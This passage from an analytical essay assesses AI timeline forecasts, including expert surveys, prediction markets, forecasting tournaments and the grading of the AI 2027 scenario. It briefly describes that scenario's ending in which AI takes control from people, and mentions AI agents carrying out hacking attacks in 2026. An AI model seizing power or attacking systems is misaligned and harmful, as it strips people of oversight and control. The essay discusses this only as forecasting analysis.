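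Misreading feasibility as adoption may explain part of this, but the order of the questions may explain more. Respondents given the occupation version were first asked for dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thought about which jobs would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who judges all tasks at once. If so, it isn't obvious which answer is better, since picturing hard cases often helps people avoid overconfidence.

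thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the two answers can't both be taken seriously, and that readers should treat 2047 as what researchers think and use 2116 only to follow changes over time. He finds 2047 high but reasonable. That is a judgement about AI, though, and the survey itself gives no reason to prefer one date. A reader who already expected AI to take a century could keep 2116 and discard 2047 in the same way.

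The changes over time are more informative than either date. Between 2022 and 2024, the predicted wait for HLMI roughly halved, from 38 years to 18, as did the predicted wait for full automation, from 142 years to 74. Answers this different would be unlikely to shift together unless researchers had changed their minds about the pace of AI.

Researchers can also revise their forecasts in the wrong direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 the AI Impacts date was almost thirty years earlier than 2076. Researchers new to the survey in 2019 gave 2060, for a slightly different target, so the same study could have been used to show either stable expectations or growing doubt.

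### LEAP and Metaculus

Respondents to surveys of this kind answer only once and aren't rewarded for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to improve on this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's several hundred experts include computer scientists, economists and AI company employees. The same experts answer repeatedly, and many of the questions resolve within a year or two, so the institute can score their forecasts.

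Portfolio reports that LEAP's public participants expected less progress than its experts in 71% of forecasts. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Metaculus, a prediction website, lets anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. It gives more weight to recent predictions, so its forecast date for AGI can shift within days of a new model's release. But forecasters choose which questions to answer, and a question about AGI attracts people who find AGI plausible.

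Metaculus's date for AGI, 2033 in February 2026, and the LEAP experts' 2050 also refer to different targets. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, while Metaculus requires one system that can

- pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it
- put together a complicated model car from the instructions
- score well on a broad set of exam questions
- solve interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

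A system without a robot body could meet LEAP's definition but fail Metaculus's model car test, while a system that passed all four Metaculus tests could still be a poor lawyer or accountant. Neither target is strictly harder, though most people would find it easier to imagine a machine passing the Metaculus tests soon. There is no formula for converting a forecast of 2033 for one target into a date for the other.

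Some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 published AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The poll's definition of AGI was a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said such a system exists, and another 24% expected one within two years. But 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Still, it shows that when AGI is loosely defined, researchers disagree about whether it already exists as well as when it will arrive.

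### Scores from 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of nearer events can now be checked, and the early ones were mostly too low. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best AI system then scored about 7%. The forecast was 13%, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the forecast was 57% and the result was 67.5%. But the forecasters overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

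The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who tried to persuade one another. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those concerned AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

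| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

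The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the figures in each column would make these outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same few advances in language models drove all four outcomes, so the evidence in the experts' favor is weaker than that ratio suggests. The olympiad question alone gives a ratio of less than four.

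Superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about green technology, so a general habit of expecting new technology to disappoint doesn't explain their AI forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million.

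The experts in green technology were even further off, with forecasts of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. In both fields, the specialists expected more of their technology than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the green technology experts less accurate. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from an enthusiasm common among specialists, which happened to be justified in AI. Four related questions aren't enough to distinguish that enthusiasm from real insight.

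Across all the short-run questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as averaging should when people make different mistakes, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

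### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, gives a better impression of forecasters. It asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
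| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and AI did worse than expected only on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some forecasters had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking skills would bring unwelcome attention.

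Revenue surprised forecasters more. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, when revenue at the end of 2024 was really about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The same forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, so they didn't consistently underestimate the effects of AI.

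Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

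These forecasters were an unusual group. Most heard of the survey through the AI Digest's social media posts or newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their good benchmark forecasts do little to support that date, because Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better.

### Forecasts for 2026 that AI has already passed

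LEAP panelists' forecasts for the same mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, were far too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most panelists. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd joined, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Unless the two questions differed in some important detail, accuracy depended more on who answered than on how recent their information was.

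Like the public's forecast for METR's time horizon, other LEAP forecasts were too low. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming problems, at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the panel's average, but he says AI reached 53% a year early. Published scores for this benchmark differ, so the size of his error is uncertain.

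A list of forecasts that AI has already exceeded is also bound to make forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast can be proved too low before its deadline but can't be proved too high until the deadline arrives. Suppose ten forecasts are due in December, and five will prove too low and five too high. By the autumn, a reviewer might find several that were too low, but she couldn't yet identify any that were too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may turn out to be too high.

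This explains at most part of the pattern. Steinhardt's questions, the questions on working hours, and most of the AI Digest's questions had fixed dates, and AI still beat the forecasts on them more often than it fell short. In most of these contests, forecasters underestimated AI on technical tests but did better on slower changes. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any.

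The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, which could take years. If it holds, the median forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so people who follow AI closely were also surprised.

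Todd finds that the heads of AI companies have mostly been a little too optimistic, and that what they promise within six months tends to arrive in six to eighteen months. They see unreleased models and decide what their companies work on, which helps them predict the near term but helps much less with the 2030s. Their companies also need investors, which may encourage optimism. Their public remarks rarely come with probabilities or resolution criteria, so scoring them requires a lot of interpretation.

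### Does short-term skill carry over?

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to find out whether forecasters who did well on near-term questions would agree with one another about the long term, which would give others a reason to listen to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks was close to zero for every risk it checked.

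The test could have missed a weak link. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck on the 38 short-run questions also makes any real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The test would probably have detected a strong link. However, most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so the result is better evidence about general forecasting skill than about skill at forecasting AI.

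On each of the four AI questions, however, AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters. They also put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. But the groups differ in so many ways that the experts' greater accuracy on these questions can't show that they are right about extinction or about when AGI will arrive.

A deeper reason for the missing link is that people with very different timelines can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what a high score means than about how fast scores will rise. Both could answer a hundred more benchmark questions accurately, and it would still be unclear which of them to believe. Questions about what AI does in real workplaces would be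 more useful, if the two would answer them differently.

One tournament question comes closer to the real dispute. It depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (0.99/0.91), and neither group will have much reason to change its view. People who give low probabilities to early arrival therefore need many years of correct forecasts to show they were right, though a single event could discredit them.

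For forecasts a few years ahead, I would give some weight to a forecaster's good record on AI questions, and rather less to a good record on elections and wars. Neither record deserves much weight for 2040 or 2050, because forecasters disagree mainly about the step from test scores to general ability, which no resolved question has covered.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly and now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). The test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have read the answers in its training data.

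An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions cheaply and consistently. This helps with the problem of small samples, since even a tiny bias becomes detectable over enough questions. The forecaster can also show its reasoning and produce a new forecast every day, which few experts have time to do.

However, such a system is best suited to ordinary questions, which usually have many similar past cases, plenty of current news and often a market price to start from. The arrival of AGI has no past cases, and a model that forecasts it has learned from the same papers, blog posts and Metaculus pages as everyone else. If the model also forecasts 2033, that adds little independent evidence, because its errors are highly correlated with those of the people it learned from (a high ρ in the earlier formula).

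Researchers could test AI forecasters on surprises that have already happened. They could give the tournament's questions to a model trained only on text from before the summer of 2022 and see whether it would have given the olympiad gold a 2% chance, a 9% chance or something higher. If the model predicted that surprise without also predicting several that never happened, its forecasts of future surprises would deserve more attention. Keeping later information out is difficult because developers often add newer text in the final stages of training. There are also few past surprises to test on, and faster AI forecasting can't increase that number.

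## Scenarios and how they can be tested

The writer of a scenario has to describe what happens before AGI arrives, whereas a researcher answering a survey can give even odds of AGI by 2047 without doing so. Many scenario writers, however, don't offer their stories as predictions.

### Scenarios as preparation

Modern scenario work began with the study of nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out how a war between the United States and the Soviet Union might start, escalate and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no past cases to draw on. He wanted officials to think through decisions they preferred to avoid and to find the gaps in their plans, and even an unlikely scenario could help with that.

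Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell. His early scenarios, in 1971, combined the obvious uncertainties about oil into several futures. By his later account, managers found little use for these scenarios, so he tried to change what managers took for granted by showing how many unlikely things would have to happen for oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Business writers usually credit Shell with reacting faster than its rivals, though much of the evidence comes from Shell's own planners.

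Wack also separated outcomes that past events had already determined from those that were still uncertain. He pointed out that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The closest equivalents in AI are chips that companies have already ordered and data centres they have started to build.

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how to calculate them. The usual advice is to choose an action that does acceptably in many futures, even if it isn't the best one for the most likely future. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* looks for strategies that would work in either of two futures, one in which AGI abruptly transforms the economy and one in which AI spreads like earlier technologies.

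Suppose, as an invented example, that a government has three options. The figures show how much harm it would suffer in each future, in arbitrary units:

| Option | AGI within three years | AGI in the 2040s | No AGI this century | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Small expert team and a prepared plan | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

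Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the same future. If AGI arrives within three years, waiting does 80 units more harm than a crash programme. The small team's regret is never more than 20 units, so a planner who wants to limit regret will choose the small team without estimating how likely each future is.

The odds still matter when the planner decides which futures to include. Suppose she adds a column for AGI next month, with harms of 100, 90 and 30. The team's largest regret rises to 60, and the crash programme, still at 40, becomes the best choice. Leaving that column out requires a rough judgement that AGI next month is too unlikely to include.

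Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to work out which futures need a plan. They say investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, and safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do. They admit that much of this preparation may come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. Readers can judge the advice on its reasoning, but the review's summary of the field is less independent than it looks. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of it under human review, and these models were trained on much of the same literature.

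*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized quick analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. All of these would also help against an ordinary cyberattack, so the exercise could be worthwhile even if a robot insurgency never happens. Zvi applies a similar test to plans for 2027. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

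The think tank CFG contrasts sets of scenarios, such as the IPCC's climate scenarios, with a single-path story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Each scenario in a set used for planning only has to be possible, but a writer who offers one story as a best guess is also making a claim about how likely it is.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

If a scenario has twelve steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 0.8¹², or about 7%, chance of coming true. If each step is 90% likely, the chance is still only 28%. Each step would have to be about 94% likely for the whole scenario to have an even chance.

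People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it includes an extra event, although adding an event can only make the whole scenario less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% without the invasion and 0.47% with it. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it.

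The ending of a scenario can be likely even if the whole scenario is unlikely, because other paths may lead to the same ending. If one scenario has a 7% chance and ten others with the same ending have a 3% chance each, the ending has a 37% chance. A scenario with a 7% chance can also be more likely than any other equally detailed scenario. The low probability is a good reason not to expect every step to come true, but a critic rejecting the ending has to consider the other paths too.

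Detail also makes a forecaster's assumptions visible, so readers can check them. Someone who predicts only "AGI by 2027" can leave open which company builds it, how far ahead that company is and whether the public gets to use its best systems, but someone who writes a story has to decide. *AI 2027*, for example, put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 its authors thought the real lead among American companies was two months at most. The difference matters for their story because a company with rivals close behind has less time to stop and check its systems.

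### A story from 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It covers 2022 to 2026 year by year. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he says in the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

In their notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland list what the earlier story predicted correctly: the rise of chatbots, models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power to answer a question, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the publication date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is a colleague who also helped write *AI 2027*.

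The story also got some things wrong. AI propaganda and censorship play a large part in it and split the internet into rival ideological territories. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, quotes an *AI 2027* co-author admitting that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo also expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in late 2022.

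Kokotajlo's success is stronger evidence of skill if few other people tried. Suppose an informed writer with no special talent for forecasting has a 2% chance of doing as well as he did. If twelve such people wrote comparable stories, the chance that at least one would succeed by luck is about 22%. If two hundred did, it is about 98%. Nobody has counted the attempts, and people are more likely to remember a story that came true.

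Few people in 2021 were writing year-by-year accounts of AI in such detail, so the right number is probably closer to twelve than to two hundred. OpenAI also hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, before most of its predictions had come due, so he wasn't picked out only in hindsight. But many of his correct predictions follow from one belief, that language models would keep improving as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. They are good evidence that he was right about that when many researchers weren't, and weaker evidence that he can predict politics or the effects of superhuman AI. *AI 2027* provides a better test because people chose to track its predictions before they knew the results.

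### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI to write *AI 2027*. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its systems automate much of its coding in early 2026 and outperform the best human programmers by March 2027. Over the rest of 2027, AI takes over more of the research and advances towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Late that year the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI takes control from people. In the other, it slows down to build systems that people can understand and control. The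 authors finished the race ending first, then wrote the other because they also wanted to show how things might go better.

The title of AI 2027 gave the authors' most likely single year, which was earlier than their medians. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and his co-authors' medians were later. AI can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it, which can make the median later. The authors added a note to their website in November 2025 to explain this.

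Writing a story one step at a time can also make it too fast. Suppose each of four stages has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. A writer who always picks the most likely next development gets a story that lasts 24 months, but all four stages take 6 months only about 6% of the time. The median total is 42 months, and the most likely total is 48. The authors arrived at 2027 as their most likely year by forecasting the date as a whole, so this error may not have affected it. They would need to check separately whether the stages follow one another too quickly.

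### Grading the first year

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a simple procedure. Write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and stretch or compress the rest of the story to match. For each measure,

pace = actual progress / predicted progress

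On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%. Counted in percentage points, that is 2.5 out of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. Other measures did much better:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
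| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's 80% time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | About 17% of the predicted pace |

The project concluded that progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave a result between 58% and 66%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

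The project prefers the lower figures because it doesn't want computing power to dominate the grade. That is sensible, since the main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power. If the seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only about 53% to give a mean of 75%. But the project chose among these averages when it already knew the results, and the choice affects the date. The scenario has 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027, and 33 months to the end of that year. Dividing those by the pace gives new dates for the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence:

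| Pace | Period begins | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

At 65%, the project also allowed for slower future growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI 2027's grade for time horizons depends on which version of its prediction is used. METR's results advanced at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the original graph, which contained an error. They advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the same forecasting model, which the forecasters chose afterwards as a fairer version of their prediction. A strict grader would use 0.66, because readers in April 2025 saw only the graph. Someone judging the model behind the graph would use 1.04.

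The 17% score for AI's effect on research may be too harsh. A critic at Second Thoughts emphasized this low score, and a co-author of the scenario replied that it mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. The team wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning.

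Measured progress can depend heavily on which estimate of the starting point is used. As a hypothetical example, suppose the authors thought AI made research 1.10 times as fast at the start of the year and predicted 1.30 by the end. They later decide that the true figures were 1.00 at the start and 1.13 at the end. Progress is then 0.03 of the predicted 0.20 increase, or 15%, if measured from the old starting point, but 0.13 of 0.20, or 65%, if measured from the new one.

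### Can the authors grade themselves?

These choices could let authors grade themselves too generously, but the early grading shows little sign of this. *AI 2027*'s authors gave themselves a lower grade than at least one outsider did. That outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events in late September 2025 were only about a month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August had essentially come true. Its verdict was generous, because at the end of the year AI had still not reached the 85% on SWE-bench Verified that the scenario predicted.

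Comparing *AI 2027* with other people's forecasts is a better test than grading it alone, because it shows how hard the predictions were. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, reviews an AI Digest survey in which the median forecast for AI companies' revenue was too low by almost half. *AI 2027* was only slightly too low for OpenAI's revenue. The scenario did worse than the survey on SWE-bench Verified, where the survey's forecasters predicted a similar score but allowed until December to reach it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the survey, since the scenario came out a few months later. It also isn't fully independent, because the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped write the review.

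Revenue has since pulled further ahead. *AI 2027* gave its leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI above $40 billion in August. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so Anthropic was probably past the scenario's figure. The author who replied to Second Thoughts said valuations had also roughly caught up.

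The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade from 65% to between 70% and 90% in August. Some of this may reflect faster progress, but the project had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well. It also began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. There are reasons for each change, but because the project didn't grade one fixed list both times, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

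The project's largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey chosen to measure it. The project's forecasters believe that AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonder whether they should have chosen another measure. They may be right, but forecasters who replace a measure only when the result is bad will overstate their accuracy.

The scenario also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI efforts together by mid-2026 and prioritize computing power. The project saw no sign of this. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate. By one estimate the gap was four months, but that would imply a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by August, and the project doubted that one existed.

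### From trends to feedback

Most of the predictions graded so far continue trends that were visible in April 2025. Some described the present, such as the scenario's account of how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, which its authors admit was already true at publication. Predictions about computing power are also fairly safe a year ahead, for the same reason as Wack's flood. A comment under *sorenj's shortform* argues that events have so far covered the part of *AI 2027* that was easy to predict. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

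The scenario departs from the trends in 2026. In a typical curve from its model, AI's 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR's figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take 5.3 doublings, or one about every six weeks. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. The good grade for time horizons in 2025 is therefore little evidence of whether the curve bends upwards as steeply as the authors thought. METR's tasks are too short to measure a 120-hour horizon, so it may be impossible to grade this prediction properly.

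AI's effect on research matters most to the rest of the scenario, and its grade has changed the most. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than a year earlier, this measure had been among those furthest behind.

The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while Lifland and colleagues put the speedup in overall progress at 1.7. The smaller number can still be ahead of schedule, because overall progress also comes from larger training runs. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from better software, and software now improves *u* times as fast, then

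overall pace = (1 − s) + s × u

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that software accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress. With the same shares, an overall pace of 1.7 means that software is improving 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, ahead of the scenario's 1.9. But METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, software would be improving only about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, behind the scenario. One report is therefore compatible with the scenario's central measure being either early or late.

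Outsiders can't narrow this range without the evidence that Anthropic removed. Even that evidence might not be enough, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In 2025 anyone could check a benchmark score or a valuation, but the scenario's later claims are mainly about what happens inside one company.

*AI 2027* also requires the pace of progress to keep rising. Cotra argues that even keeping progress at twice its old rate would require AI to help researchers more and more, since improvements get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before. If Anthropic's pace is still about 1.9 times its old rate at the end of 2027, AI's contribution will probably have grown, but the scenario will have been wrong about the explosion it describes for that year.

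The consequences are even further from being tested. In both endings, much depends on what goals very capable AI systems have and whether people can control them. AI agents carried out several hacking attacks in 2026, which is evidence about how well companies control today's systems, but it doesn't show whether a far more capable system would try to take power or succeed.

The two endings make this part harder to grade, because one of them could look right whether things go badly or well. Since August the authors have also assumed in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, the authors could blame a slowdown, and their critics could answer that superintelligence was never coming.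 To prevent that argument, the authors would have to say beforehand how likely they consider each ending and how much of a slowdown would excuse a missed forecast.

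## Writing predictions about order and timing that can fail

In March 2025 Anthropic made a forecast that is now falling due. In a blog post about its advice to the White House science office, the company said it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The post gave no test for deciding whether the forecast had come true. The AI safety group Redwood Research proposed one that autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

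### Making a vague claim testable

Anthropic worded the claim differently in different places. The blog post said "we expect", while the advice itself said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In an essay the post cited, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Redwood Research assumed the claim meant a probability of about 50%, though some of the wording sounded more like 25%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

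Redwood Research's 6% forecast implies a 94% chance that powerful AI won't arrive on time. That is 1.9 times the chance implied by a 50% forecast, but only 1.25 times the chance implied by a 25% forecast. A miss would therefore be weak evidence against Anthropic's view, and weaker still if the company could choose the milder wording afterwards. An arrival on time would be much stronger evidence against Redwood Research's view, because it is about eight times as likely under the 50% forecast as under the 6% forecast, and about four times as likely under the 25% forecast.

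Amodei's definition also had to be made testable. He had described systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Nobody can observe "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" directly, so Redwood Research listed the work such systems could take over: all or nearly all AI research, the scientific research that people in most companies and laboratories can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast is clearly false. The result could still be disputed if AI can do the first by then but not the other two.

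To get earlier tests, Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It borrowed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, where a comparable system appears in September 2027. Events in October 2025 seemed about four months behind that scenario, so its remaining 27 months had to fit into 17, and each stage had to take about 60% as long. For example, the scenario's superhuman coder comes six months before the comparable system, so it comes three and a half months before March 2027 in the compressed version.

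| Due | What the compressed timeline requires | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes engineers 1.8 times as fast and completes most tasks that take them a day | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Speed disputed, task length not shown |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks that take many months | Speed disputed, task length not shown |
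| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | Not yet due; people still directed the work in October |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

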